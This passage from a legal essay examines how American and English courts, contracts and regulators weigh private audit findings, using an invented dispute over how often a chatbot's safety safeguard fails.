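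| Colorado SB 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Protects developers that comply with their duties | Presumption of reasonable care, with no audit needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Protects providers that follow harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity, with no special weight for an auditor's finding |
| EU AI Act, Article 42 (cybersecurity) | Protects providers with a certificate or statement under an EU scheme | Presumption limited to cybersecurity requirements |
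| EU AI Act, certificates from notified bodies | Allow the provider to sell the system | Evidence of conformity; authorities may still act |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Exposes providers of general-purpose models to evaluation | Can support Commission action; no presumption that the findings are true |

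## How do courts weigh findings made outside the courtroom?

No AI audit law passed so far in the United States specifies how much weight a court should give an auditor's findings. If the hospital sues in federal court, the ordinary rules of evidence determine whether the jury hears about the 10 failures in 500. Those rules are designed mainly for witnesses who testify under oath and answer the other side's questions, but an audit report is a document whose author may never come to court.

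### The hearsay objection

The developer would probably first object that the report is hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Rule 802, as published by U.S. Courts, excludes hearsay unless a federal statute or another rule allows it. The auditor's sentence about 10 failures is hearsay if the hospital offers it to prove that the safeguard failed 10 times.

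The chatbot's replies are not hearsay, because Rule 801 covers only statements made by a person. The hospital could offer the transcripts as evidence once a witness had shown they were genuine. But it would still need someone to explain why those 10 replies count as failures, and that explanation would again depend on how the auditor chose to measure failures.

The report also isn't hearsay if the hospital offers it only to show that the developer had been warned, but proof of a warning doesn't help the court decide whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 2%.

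For that, the hospital might turn to the business records exception in Rule 803(6). It covers a record of an event, condition or opinion if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time and the organisation routinely makes such records in its regular work. A qualified witness or a written certification has to establish this, and the opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. Testing models is an auditing firm's regular work, so its test logs could well qualify. The finished report would be harder to admit, especially if the hospital's lawyers ordered it after the break-in, because judges distrust records prepared for a lawsuit. An annual audit under the Illinois law would have a better chance, since neither side commissioned it for the case.

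The developer's own logs fit the exception better than either. They can also settle whether the developer ran a required test, because Rule 803(7) lets a party use a missing entry to show that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly kept records of such things. An auditor who found no record of the test would have been relying on the developer's files, so the hospital could introduce the missing entry as evidence without asking the jury to rely on the auditor's finding.

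### Calling the auditor as an expert

A simpler course is to bring the auditor to court, since live testimony is not hearsay. An auditor who gives an expert opinion has to satisfy Rule 702. Under the wording in force since December 2023, the party calling an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony has enough facts or data behind it;
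- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under the last requirement, if the auditor in the invented dispute had used only requests disguised as homework questions, a judge could let the jury hear the count but exclude any claim that the safeguard fails on 2% of all harmful requests.

Rule 702 requires an expert witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, but not to be independent. Even an auditor with a state designation would have to satisfy the judge about its method. The auditor's fees and hopes of future work are matters for cross-examination. The developer's engineers must meet the same requirements if they give expert opinions about the failure rate, and their employment does not disqualify them.

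If the auditor does not testify, the hospital's expert may still be able to use the report. Rule 703 allows an expert to base an opinion on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. The hospital normally could not show the report to the jury on this basis unless it persuaded the judge that the report's value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighed any prejudicial effect.

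Rule 705 also lets the developer's lawyer require an expert to disclose the underlying facts and data on cross-examination. If Illinois's limits on copying and note-taking left the auditor with little to disclose, the developer would benefit at trial from restrictions it had imposed itself.

The auditor may also have used a program, perhaps another AI model, to decide which of the 500 replies were failures. If the hospital offered the program's results without an expert to vouch for them, Rule 702 might not apply, because it covers the testimony of witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts the federal evidence rules, has studied this gap for three years. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes the problem as machine-generated evidence that would face Rule 702 if a human expert offered it, and discusses a new Rule 707 in response. This approach differs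 sharply from that of English courts, which have presumed for decades that a computer was working properly. In December 2025 the committee was not yet asking its parent committee to act. Even without a new rule, an auditor who testifies should expect questions about how often the grading program agreed with human reviewers.

### The developer's own words

The hospital can use the developer's statements much more easily. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by the opposing party is not hearsay, and neither is one by its employee on a matter within the scope of the job. The hearsay rule would therefore not exclude the system card or an engineer's email admitting that the safeguard "fails all the time."

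The rule allows a statement to be used only against the party that made it, so the developer could not rely on the rule to introduce its own system card as proof of the 0.2%. The developer would have to qualify the test results as business records or call the engineers who ran the tests, whom the hospital could then question.

An outside audit can become the developer's statement too, because Rule 801(d)(2) covers statements that a party has adopted or authorised someone else to make. Suppose the developer posts a largely favourable audit on its website and says the report confirms that its product is safe. The hospital could argue that the developer had adopted the whole report, including a paragraph about weak results on disguised requests. The argument is much weaker for an adverse report that Illinois law forced the developer to publish, since obeying the law does not show that the developer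 believed the findings. Hiring a firm to examine a product also does not clearly authorise the firm to speak for the company.

A developer that expects to be sued may have its lawyers commission the audit, claim that the report is protected as work prepared for litigation, and hope to reveal only the favourable findings. Rule 502 makes that risky in federal court. If a company intentionally gives up protection for one document, it also loses protection for undisclosed material on the same subject that should in fairness be considered with it. A developer that relied on a favourable audit could therefore have to hand over an unfavourable one.

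### Official reports have an easier route

Rule 803(8) is more lenient toward government investigations. In a civil case, it admits a public office's factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, without requiring anyone from the office to testify first, unless the opponent shows that the sources or circumstances make them untrustworthy. This is about as close as the hearsay rules come to deferring to an outside investigator, but the jury may still reject the findings.

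The U.S. Supreme Court decided what counts as a factual finding in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). In 1982 a Navy training plane crashed, killing the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the companies that had built and serviced the plane, claiming that the engine had lost power. The companies blamed the pilots and offered as evidence a report that a Navy officer had completed within six weeks of the crash. The officer conceded that it was "almost impossible to determine exactly what happened", but said the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another aircraft. The trial judge admitted that opinion, and the jury found for the companies.

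An appeals court held that the rule covered facts but not opinions. Congress had left no clear guidance, because a House committee wanted to exclude opinions in official reports and a Senate committee objected to that reading. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that an investigator's conclusions may be admitted as evidence if they are based on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. The Court thought fact and opinion differed only in degree. For example, the Navy officer had listed as a fact that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but he had presumably inferred this from the wreckage.

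*Beech* therefore admits measurement choices and inferences along with observed facts. This is tolerable in a rule about admissibility because the jury can give a doubtful inference as little weight as it likes. A rule that required the jury to start from the auditor's conclusion would need to separate more clearly what the auditor saw from what the auditor inferred. The Court also left open whether the rule covers legal conclusions, such as a finding that a company broke its duty.

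The main safeguard is the judge's power to exclude all or part of an untrustworthy report. The rule's drafters suggested considering how promptly the investigation took place, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the prospect of litigation might have biased the report. The Court mentioned a similar case in Ohio, where a judge had excluded a Navy crash report because an inexperienced officer had investigated a highly complex subject. The same questions suit AI audits. A late audit may have tested a different version of the model, and a developer that never had a chance to answer the findings may be able to point to an obvious mistake.

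The case also involved selective quotation. John Rainey, the instructor's husband and also a flight instructor, had written to the Navy officer arguing at length that the engine had failed. In court, the companies' lawyer asked him about two passages that seemed to support pilot error, and the trial judge stopped Rainey's lawyer from asking about the rest. The Supreme Court held that this had given the jury a distorted picture and that Rainey should have been allowed to complete it. Likewise, if the hospital quoted the 2% from an audit report, the developer could insist on including the paragraph explaining that the auditor had used only disguised requests.

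### Why a private auditor does not qualify automatically

Rule 803(8) applies to a record or statement of "a public office". A private firm does not become a public office just because a statute requires the audit or a state agency has designated it. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, and in California the public registry must disclaim any endorsement by the state. Both facts would make it hard to present the auditor's report as the government's own finding.

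The hospital would be in a stronger position if a public office followed up on the auditor's work. Suppose the Illinois attorney general investigated the developer, checked the auditor's transcripts, repeated some of the tests and issued a report concluding that the safeguard failed at about the rate the auditor had found. That report could qualify for the public-records exception to the hearsay rule, though the developer could attack it as untrustworthy if officials had merely copied the auditor's figures. Congress could also create a separate exception for licensed auditors, since Rule 802 allows exceptions made by federal statute. The hospital could then present the auditor's findings without calling a witness, but under Rule 301 and ordinary principles it would still have to persuade the jury.

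### Why Congress excludes accident-board reports

Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report from evidence in a damages suit over matters in the report. The bar applies even though the Board, which investigates plane crashes for the federal government, might seem an ideal candidate for deference. It is independent of the airlines and regulates nobody, and a Senate committee praised its impartiality and thoroughness in 1996.

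The reasons appear in an appeals court opinion by Chief Judge Edwards (1999), in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board*. In September 1996 the cargo on a Federal Express flight caught fire, and the crew made an emergency landing before the fire destroyed the plane. Investigators soon focused on a DNA synthesizer owned by Chiron and made by PerSeptive. Both companies took part in the investigation, because the Board's rules allow this when a company's products may have contributed to an accident. They thought something else on board might have started the fire and asked for the cargo list, but the Board refused because Federal Express considered it a trade secret. By then Federal Express was suing both companies, and they feared that the Board's report would count against them. The court dismissed their case against the Board, partly because the report could not be used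 in Federal Express's suit at all.

Edwards explained that the Board investigates to prevent accidents, and that letting its reports into lawsuits would entangle it in the litigants' interests. The Senate committee he quoted had worried in 1990 that investigators would spend their time defending old decisions. The Board also needs technical help from the companies under suspicion, which must sign a statement that they are not taking part to prepare for litigation. If the Board's conclusions could decide who paid damages, the companies would have more reason to steer the investigation, and victims, who rarely take part, would face conclusions they had no chance to influence.

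The ban covers only some accident reports. Some early courts had admitted "factual" parts of Board reports so that victims could prove their cases, and in 1975 the Board drew the line more clearly in its regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, current to July 2026, a Board accident report, which contains the Board's determinations, including probable cause, is barred, but a party may offer a factual accident report, which contains the results of an individual investigator's work. Litigants still try to get around this distinction. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a Washington State case in which the judge struck both a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, so Rule 703 did not allow the report's contents in through the expert.

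Congress has also barred the use of railroad accident reports in damages suits, including the reports railroads must file about themselves. The Air Force investigates serious accidents twice to keep safety inquiries separate from legal ones. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the safety investigation promises confidentiality to some witnesses, and a "collateral" investigation gathers evidence for courts-martial and other formal proceedings.

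The same tension arises in AI audits. Engineers may tell an auditor more about a weak safeguard if they know that a hospital's lawyer will never read their answers. But excluding the whole report could leave the hospital with no evidence of what went wrong. The Board's split, which Illinois law does not make, offers a reasonable compromise. The jury would see the auditor's transcripts and test logs, but not the auditor's opinion on the cause or on whether the safeguard was adequate.

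### Experts whom the court appoints

Under Rule 706, a judge who distrusts both sides' tests can appoint another expert, chosen by the judge or by agreement between the parties. The expert must tell the parties about any findings, and either side may question the expert before trial and in court. In most civil cases, the parties split the cost as the judge directs. Both sides may still call their own experts. In the chatbot case, an appointed expert could test the version the intruder used, with requests that neither side had picked.

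Rule 706 gives the appointed expert's findings no formal priority, but they seem to carry a great deal of practical weight. Cecil and Willging (1993) surveyed all 537 active federal district judges for *Court-Appointed Experts*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Of the 431 who replied, only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and just over half of those had done so only once. Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in total, although 87% of the judges who answered the question thought that such experts could be helpful in at least some kinds of case.

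Cecil and Willging interviewed 68 of the judges who had appointed experts. Judges and juries both tended to reach conclusions consistent with the appointed expert's advice, and Cecil and Willging thought concern about undue influence was reasonable. The study can't show whether people followed these experts because the court had appointed them or because the experts were right. Judges mostly described their latest appointment from memory, and the interviews identified only seven jury trials in which an appointed expert testified. The findings are also more than 30 years old.

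In six of those seven trials the jury learned that the court had appointed the expert. In one, the side that the expert's opinion favoured called the witness "with great flourish", had the appointment order read aloud and asked several questions about neutrality and payment. Some judges thought that jurors should know who had paid the expert. Two judges told the jury that the appointment gave the testimony no extra weight, and one of them disliked the procedure because he did not want his choice to influence the jury. Jurors might also give a registered AI auditor's testimony extra weight, though less than a court-appointed expert's, if they took registration for official approval.

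The reasons judges gave for appointing so few experts are relevant to AI cases. The judges saw an appointment as an extraordinary step for when the parties' own evidence had failed to inform the court. Many did not see the need for an expert until the eve of trial, and paying one was difficult when one side was poor. A hospital could probably afford its share, but a patient whose records the intruder had stolen might not.

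A judge can also appoint a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, who may hold hearings, take evidence and recommend findings of fact. Before 2003, a judge in a non-jury case had to accept a master's findings unless they were clearly wrong. The current rule requires the judge to decide any objection to them afresh, unless the parties agree, with the court's approval, to a lighter review or to treat the findings as final. So even an investigator who works under a judge's supervision gets strong deference only if the parties consent. Some judges in the study preferred to appoint accountants under Rule 706 instead, because the parties could then cross-examine them.

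### Two ways to adjust the weight

Outside the law of evidence, the Supreme Court has twice described how courts should adjust the weight they give to someone else's decision. *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) concerned workers at a meat-packing plant who claimed overtime for nights they spent on call in case of fire. The federal official who enforced the wage law had published his views on when waiting counts as work. The Court held that his views did not bind judges, but that judges should give them weight according to how thoroughly he had considered the question, how valid his reasoning was, and how consistent it was with what he had said before and since.

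These criteria apply fairly easily to the auditor's 2% figure. Thoroughness would depend on the number and variety of the requests and on the auditor's access to the system. The auditor's reasoning would have to show how its conclusions follow from the 10 failures. Consistency would count against an auditor that treated a partial answer as a failure in this audit but as a success in an audit for another client.

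In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), an insurer both decided disability claims under an employer's benefit plan and paid the successful ones, so it saved money whenever it refused a claim. The plan gave the insurer discretion, which courts normally respect. The Supreme Court held that a judge must nonetheless count this conflict of interest as one factor in deciding whether the insurer had abused that discretion. The conflict matters more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and much less if it has taken real steps to prevent bias, such as separating the staff who decide claims from those who manage its finances.

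Applied to audits, this would reduce the weight of a clean finding by a firm that wanted the developer's business next year, and of an adverse finding by a firm that works mainly for people suing developers. A fee that did not depend on the result would restore some of that weight. The developer's own 0.2% figure would lose more weight than either finding, unless the testers had been shielded from the team trying to release the product.

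Both cases apply here only by analogy. *Skidmore* concerned a public official interpreting a law he was responsible for enforcing, and *Glenn* concerned a plan administrator whom the plan had given the power to decide. A private auditor has neither kind of authority over the hospital's claim. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result in *Glenn* but objected that judges would now give every conflict some uncertain amount of weight. Under such a test, a developer choosing an auditor could not easily predict how far a court would trust the audit. Still, the approach lets a judge give a careful audit by a slightly conflicted firm most of the credit it deserves, which a simple accept-or-reject rule cannot do.

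### Contesting a report that may decide the case

When a judge cannot easily check a technical finding, the chance to criticise it at trial may come too late. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997). A young woman had died after several operations at a hospital in Nancy, and her parents believed the anaesthetic had killed her. The French court hearing their claim appointed a medical expert, who interviewed hospital staff without the parents present and relied on documents they had not seen. The parents could comment only on the finished report.

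The European court found a breach of the parents' right to a fair hearing. The expert had to answer practically the same question as the judges, in a technical field the judges did not know, so his report was likely to dominate their assessment. The parents should have been able to question the witnesses and comment on the documents while the expert was still forming a view, not just dispute his report afterwards.

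American courts have had similar concerns. Cecil and Willging found judges who had let appointed experts meet one side alone, for example to ask about entries in its accounts. They warned that due process might require giving the other side notice and a chance to attend, or at least to answer what the expert had heard. They knew of no challenge to an appointed expert on this ground, but in 1982 a federal appeals court held that a special master's powers were too broad because he could report to the judge from his own observations without a formal hearing.

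Most AI audits involve only one of the eventual opponents. The auditor spends weeks with the developer's engineers, usually before the hospital has been attacked. If the hospital can cross-examine the auditor and offer its own evidence, the court can treat the report like any other. But if the law presumed a clean finding to be true, the hospital would be in much the same position as the parents in *Mantovanelli*, who had to overcome a report based on their opponent's account. A developer has a similar but weaker complaint when an auditor tests its public chatbot without its knowledge. To answer the finding properly, the developer would need at least the requests, the transcripts and the date of each test.

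Courts can give both sides an earlier say without exposing trade secrets. Three judges in the study asked their experts for a preliminary report and let them revise it after reading what the parties' experts had written. In another case, an expert had to examine a product's secret ingredients, so the judge and the parties arranged for the defendant to disclose them to the expert and discuss nothing else. A court could similarly let the hospital and the developer each propose requests for the chatbot. The expert would run them on the withdrawn version at the developer's offices, and both sides would receive the transcripts before the expert drew any conclusions.

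## When do contracts make an outside finding binding?

A court-appointed expert can only advise the court, but a buyer and a seller can agree in advance that an outsider's finding will bind them both. They choose the person and write the question. They accept the risk of a wrong answer in order to get one quickly and without a trial. Builders, oil traders and people selling companies have made such agreements for generations, so courts have often had to decide when a finding is binding.

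### Certificates

Many contracts make payment depend on what a named person certifies. On a building project this is usually the architect or engineer, but in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878) it was an army officer. Kihlberg had agreed to haul government supplies from a railway to posts in the West at rates based on distance. The contract required the army's chief quartermaster in New Mexico to measure and set the distances, and his figures were shorter than a straight line between the posts.

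The Court held Kihlberg to the quartermaster's distances anyway. The contract prescribed no way of measuring and gave the quartermaster power to set the distances as well as find them. His decision bound both sides unless he had acted fraudulently, failed to use honest judgment, or made "such gross mistake as would necessarily imply bad faith". The Court suspected that without the clause, constant disputes might have led to litigation that could ruin a contractor.

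Kihlberg was bound by the quartermaster's figures because he had agreed to accept them, even though the quartermaster worked for the government, which was paying the bill. On the same reasoning, a developer could agree to be bound by a count made by its customer's engineers, and could then challenge the count only for bad faith. In *Sweeney v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule against a builder after an army officer refused to certify a wall because, he said, neither the materials nor the workmanship met the contract. A contract can therefore also let a certifier judge whether work is adequate.

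### Expert determination

In an expert determination, the parties agree to refer a technical question to a specialist and accept the answer. In the English case Jones v Sherwood, the price of shares being sold depended on a company's sales. According to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, accountants acting as experts fixed the sales figure without giving reasons, and one side objected that the figure left out some transactions. The appeal judges refused to reopen the figure, and would have reopened it only if the accountants had materially departed from their instructions, for example by valuing shares in the wrong company.

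An expert's finding binds the parties even if it is wrong, as long as the expert followed the instructions. The losing side may still be able to sue the expert for negligence (vLex, *Premier Telecom Communications Group Ltd and Another v Darren John Webb*).

The Court of Appeal's *Begum v Hossain & Anor* (2015) shows how an expert can lose that protection. Two women who had opened a restaurant together fell out, and one agreed to buy the other's shares at a price set by a valuer. Their settlement required him to work from records that included handwritten notes of the takings. The seller's accountant thought these notes showed that the official accounts understated the restaurant's income. The valuer used only the official accounts, because he did not think it was his job to decide whether they were truthful. The court set his valuation aside because he had refused to consider the notes,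 though he would have been free to give them little weight. An AI evaluator whose contract required it to examine the developer's logs would run the same risk by ignoring them.

American law is less uniform. In *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2018), the buyer and seller of a business sold for about $1.56 billion disagreed about which tax period should receive $40 million of deductions. The buyer calculated that it owed the seller about $600,000, while the seller claimed about $16 million. The contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, acting as an expert "and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted the firm to read the early term sheets for the deal, or at least to decide for itself whether it could. The court held that judges, not the expert, interpret the limits on an expert's task unless the contract provides otherwise,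 and that this contract did not allow the firm to consider the term sheets.

An arbitrator acts much like a private judge, who can decide the whole dispute, including the law, and award damages. An expert normally settles a specified issue of fact and has no power to decide who is legally liable. Experts can also follow a less formal procedure. The Delaware court cited a 1910 Supreme Court case in which engineers valued a waterworks that the city of Omaha was buying, and examined the company's books with nobody from the city present. That would have invalidated an arbitration, but the valuation stood because there was no evidence of bad faith. The parents in *Mantovanelli* won on a similar complaint, but they had never agreed to the procedure.

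Delaware law distinguishes experts from arbitrators, but a survey the court cited found that only 24 states still do. In other states, a judge might treat an AI evaluator's count as an arbitration award, which is subject to different rules on procedure and review. In their contract, the parties can reduce that risk by choosing the governing law and stating that the evaluator acts as an expert.

Insurance policies have long used appraisal clauses, under which appraisers fix the amount of a loss and a court decides whether the policy covers it. In a 2003 Delaware case, the appraisers had included costs that the policy expressly excluded, and the state's Supreme Court held that judges must decide how far the appraisers' authority went. An insurer covering harm from AI systems could likewise have an evaluator count a safeguard's failures and leave a court to decide whether the policy covers them.

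### Manifest error and the wrong test

Commodity contracts often make an inspector's finding final except for fraud or "manifest error". This gives the losing side slightly more grounds for challenge than Jones v Sherwood, where an honest mistake binds however plain it is. "Manifest error" ordinarily means an obvious blunder, such as reporting a 20% failure rate after finding 10 failures in 500. The phrase is much less suited to a disagreement over whether a partial answer counts as a failure. A contract can prevent an argument about the phrase by listing the errors it covers.

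In the English case of Veba Oil v Petrotrade (2001), the contract was for gasoil, a fuel similar to diesel, with a maximum density of 0.876 kilograms per litre by a named test method. The inspectors measured 0.8750, but with a newer method. According to Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2010), both sides agreed that the newer method was more accurate, that inspectors at the port customarily used it, and that the cargo would also have passed the named test. The Court of Appeal still held that the result did not bind the buyer, because the parties had agreed to accept the result of a different test.

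The court allowed an exception for trivial departures that could make no difference to either party. The exception must be narrow, since the sellers lost even though everyone accepted that the cargo would have passed. *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (CMS Law-Now, 1999) describes an earlier case that is even closer to AI testing. The owners of an oil field had asked an expert to redetermine their shares of it, and the expert mapped the seabed with a different computer package from the one in the contract. The judge accepted that either side could reject a determination if the expert had materially departed from instructions. An AI evaluator that updated its test harness halfway through an audit, even in good faith, would be open to the same challenge.

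An expert can also follow the method and still miss the real problem. In a dispute over another gasoil cargo, inspectors certified that the fuel met the contract's sediment limit before it was loaded onto the Mercini Lady. Lloyd's Law Reporter records that four days later the fuel no longer met that limit. The sellers argued that the sediment limit also covered stability, so the certificate bound the buyers. According to Mondaq's *Bominflot Bunkergesellschaft fur Mineralole mbH & Co v. Petroplus Marketing AG*, the judge nevertheless concluded that an unstable cargo would not be of satisfactory quality or fit for its purpose. Similarly, a test of how a chatbot handles requests for hacking help would provide little evidence of whether it leaks its users' data.

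### A clause for buying a chatbot

Suppose a city buys the chatbot from the invented dispute and wants the safeguard to let through no more than about 1% of harmful requests. The contract could provide as follows:

1. The named evaluator tests version 4.2 of the model, with the safeguard settings in Annex A. The developer keeps that version available for 12 months.
2. The evaluator draws 2,000 requests at random from a sealed pool of 20,000, which it has built to a description approved by both sides.
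3. It sends each request once, using the test harness in Annex B. It may use a newer harness only if both sides agree in writing before the test.
4. Two graders apply the definition of a failure in Annex C, and a third decides where they differ.
5. The safeguard fails the test if it lets through more than 28 requests.
6. The evaluator sends both sides the transcripts and a draft count. They have 10 working days to point out errors, and the evaluator must answer each point in writing.
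7. Either side may then pay for one retest with 2,000 fresh requests from the pool. The evaluator adds the two counts together, and the limit becomes 56 in 4,000.
8. The evaluator acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Its final count binds the city and the developer except for fraud or manifest error, which means a mistake in arithmetic or copying that the transcripts reveal.

The limit is 28 rather than 20 (1% of 2,000) because a safeguard with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would let through more than 20 requests about 44% of the time by chance. With a limit of 28, it would fail the test only about 3% of the time, and a safeguard with a true rate of 2% would pass about 3% of the time. Both sides accept a small, known risk of a wrong result. The rule on adding the counts stops whoever lost the first test from discarding it and relying on a luckier second one.

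If the evaluator counts 41 failures, the developer can't use its own 10,000 tests to dispute the count, because it agreed that those tests would not decide this question, even if they were good. But the count settles fewer questions than the developer or the city might assume.

| Question | Effect of the evaluator's count |
|---|---|
| How many of the 2,000 requests got through? | Binds both sides |
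| Did version 4.2 pass the contract's test? | Binds both sides, because the contract fixes the limit |
| How often does the safeguard fail in daily use? | Open; the count is evidence |
| Would version 4.3 pass? | Open until someone tests it |
| Was the developer careless, or did it break a law? | Open; a court or regulator decides |
| Did the evaluator follow the agreed method? | Open; a court decides, and a material departure removes the binding effect |

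The parties can also make a finding binding only for certain purposes. *Septo Trading Inc v Tintrade Ltd* (2021), a dispute over fuel oil, involved standard terms that made a quality certificate conclusive "for invoicing purposes" but left the buyer free to claim later that the oil was bad. The city could use similar wording to settle quickly whether it must pay for the chatbot, while keeping its right to sue over defects that appear in use.

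### What public buyers ask for now

Neither of two prominent sets of AI procurement terms from 2025 and 2026 makes an outside auditor's finding binding. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) come closest. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that these clauses are optional templates, and IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that the version for lower-risk systems lacks their detailed audit terms.

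Article 20 of the high-risk version lets the public buyer audit the supplier once a year, and after any substantial modification. The buyer may hire an independent auditor at its own expense. If the buyer "establishes" that the supplier has not complied, it sets a reasonable deadline for repairs, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. These consequences follow from the buyer's conclusion and not directly from the auditor's. The clause does not make either conclusion final, so a supplier could presumably still deny the defect in court.

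The templates also leave the buyer to define the most important measurement. They require testing against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the annex for accuracy levels contains only an instruction to describe them. If a city left the annex vague, even an excellent auditor might have no agreed accuracy level to test against.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, took a different approach in its first draft AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The government could test AI systems at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose, and suspend use until the contractor fixed any performance problems. The draft provided for no outside evaluator and gave the contractor no right to answer the results. Like Kihlberg's quartermaster, the government would be checking its own supplier,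 but the draft did not call the test results conclusive.

GSA published a revised draft for comment in June 2026. It would require written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This would give contractors some protection against a hasty decision, but a chance to fix a problem doesn't by itself let them dispute that the problem existed.

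### Those who did not sign

A contract binds only those who agree to it, and the developer may not be one of them. Governments often buy AI through a reseller or a consulting firm. If the city's contract is with a reseller, the evaluator's count of 41 failures binds the reseller. The reseller could have to refund the city and then face a developer that disputes the same count. GSA's revised draft shows one remedy. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the draft's data safeguards must pass down the whole supply chain, including to developers with no direct contract with the government. An evaluation clause could pass down the same way if each company in the chain accepted it in its own contract.

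The evaluator's finding is not binding for or against the hospital, which has no contract with anyone in the chain. If the evaluator had found only three failures, the city would have to accept the chatbot, but the hospital could still try to prove that the safeguard was defective. If the evaluator had found 41, the hospital could offer the report as evidence, subject to the hearsay rules. The developer could contest the figure in that lawsuit, though it could no longer do so against the city. A regulator is also free to investigate for itself.

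The contract can specify who pays when a third party sues. Under the European Commission's templates, the supplier must cover the buyer against claims by third parties, including supervisory authorities, but only for infringements of intellectual property, data protection or similar rights. The hospital's claim for a break-in probably falls outside that list.

Outsiders who relied on the finding may have a claim against the evaluator. *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd* sets out the English view that a cargo inspection company takes responsibility for its certificate towards the buyer, and towards anyone who buys the cargo from that buyer, because it knows they will rely on the certificate. A company that bought access to the chatbot after reading the evaluator's certificate might make the same argument. The hospital would struggle to do so because it never saw the certificate and based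 no decision on it.

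## When may a regulator rely on an accredited private body?

If a regulator accepts a private body's finding instead of inspecting for itself, patients, investors or users bear much of the harm when the finding is wrong. Unlike a city that signs an evaluation clause, they did not choose the evaluator or accept the risk of a mistake. Regulators often justify this reliance by pointing to accreditation, an authority's formal recognition that a body is competent to carry out a stated kind of audit or test.

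### How accreditation works

Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation for testing chatbot safeguards. It applies to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and lists the tests it wants covered, known as its scope. Assessors read the laboratory's procedures, check its staff's qualifications and watch them carry out a test. The laboratory corrects whatever the assessors find wrong, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.

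The assessors work from standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. One of these, ISO/IEC 17011, requires accreditation bodies to revisit the laboratory at least every two years and to repeat the full assessment within five. If the laboratory's work deteriorates, the accreditation body can suspend its accreditation, remove some tests from its scope or withdraw it entirely. Accreditation bodies also assess one another.

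A regulator should check the scope of a laboratory's accreditation before relying on it, because accreditation for testing network equipment doesn't show that the laboratory can test chatbots. Even within its scope, accreditation shows only that the laboratory can do a test properly, and it may still have done a particular one badly. Withdrawing accreditation stops the laboratory from issuing more accredited reports but doesn't reveal which of its earlier reports were wrong.

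### What the certificates cover

Different standards apply to bodies that test things, bodies that certify products and bodies that certify organisations. The table shows what each kind of body could report about the chatbot in the invented dispute.

| Standard for the private body | Work it covers | What the body could report |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory testing and calibration | Version 4.2 let through 10 of 500 requests under a stated method |
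| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying products, processes and services | Version 4.2 meets a published standard for safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifying AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer has a working system for managing AI risks |

Only the laboratory's report directly addresses the disagreement between 0.2% and 2%. However, ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own method if it validates the method first. Accreditation would give a regulator good reason to believe the count of 10, but the developer could still argue that the laboratory's requests were unrealistic.

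The management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. It sets no maximum failure rate for a safeguard, so a company could hold a valid certificate whether its safeguard failed 0.2% or 2% of the time, provided it had followed its procedures for dealing with the result. The certificate is slightly more useful in a dispute over whether the company ran a required test, since the auditor would have looked at some of its test records, though perhaps not the one in dispute.

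ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the auditors who issue these certificates. IEC (2025) says it is meant to support their "competence, consistency and reliability", and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) notes that accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria. The British standards body, BSI (2025), promoted it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells the standard and certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a commercial interest in distinguishing itself from cheaper rivals. Still, without a common standard for auditors, a customer can't easily tell a certificate based on weeks of work from one based on a questionnaire.

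### The dispute over readiness

Accreditation is of little use to a regulator if hardly anyone is ready to do audits. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations made this argument in a letter opposing AB 1405. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked comprehensive audit standards, rules of conduct for auditors and the resources for such complex work. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the letter in its July 2026 analysis of SB 813.

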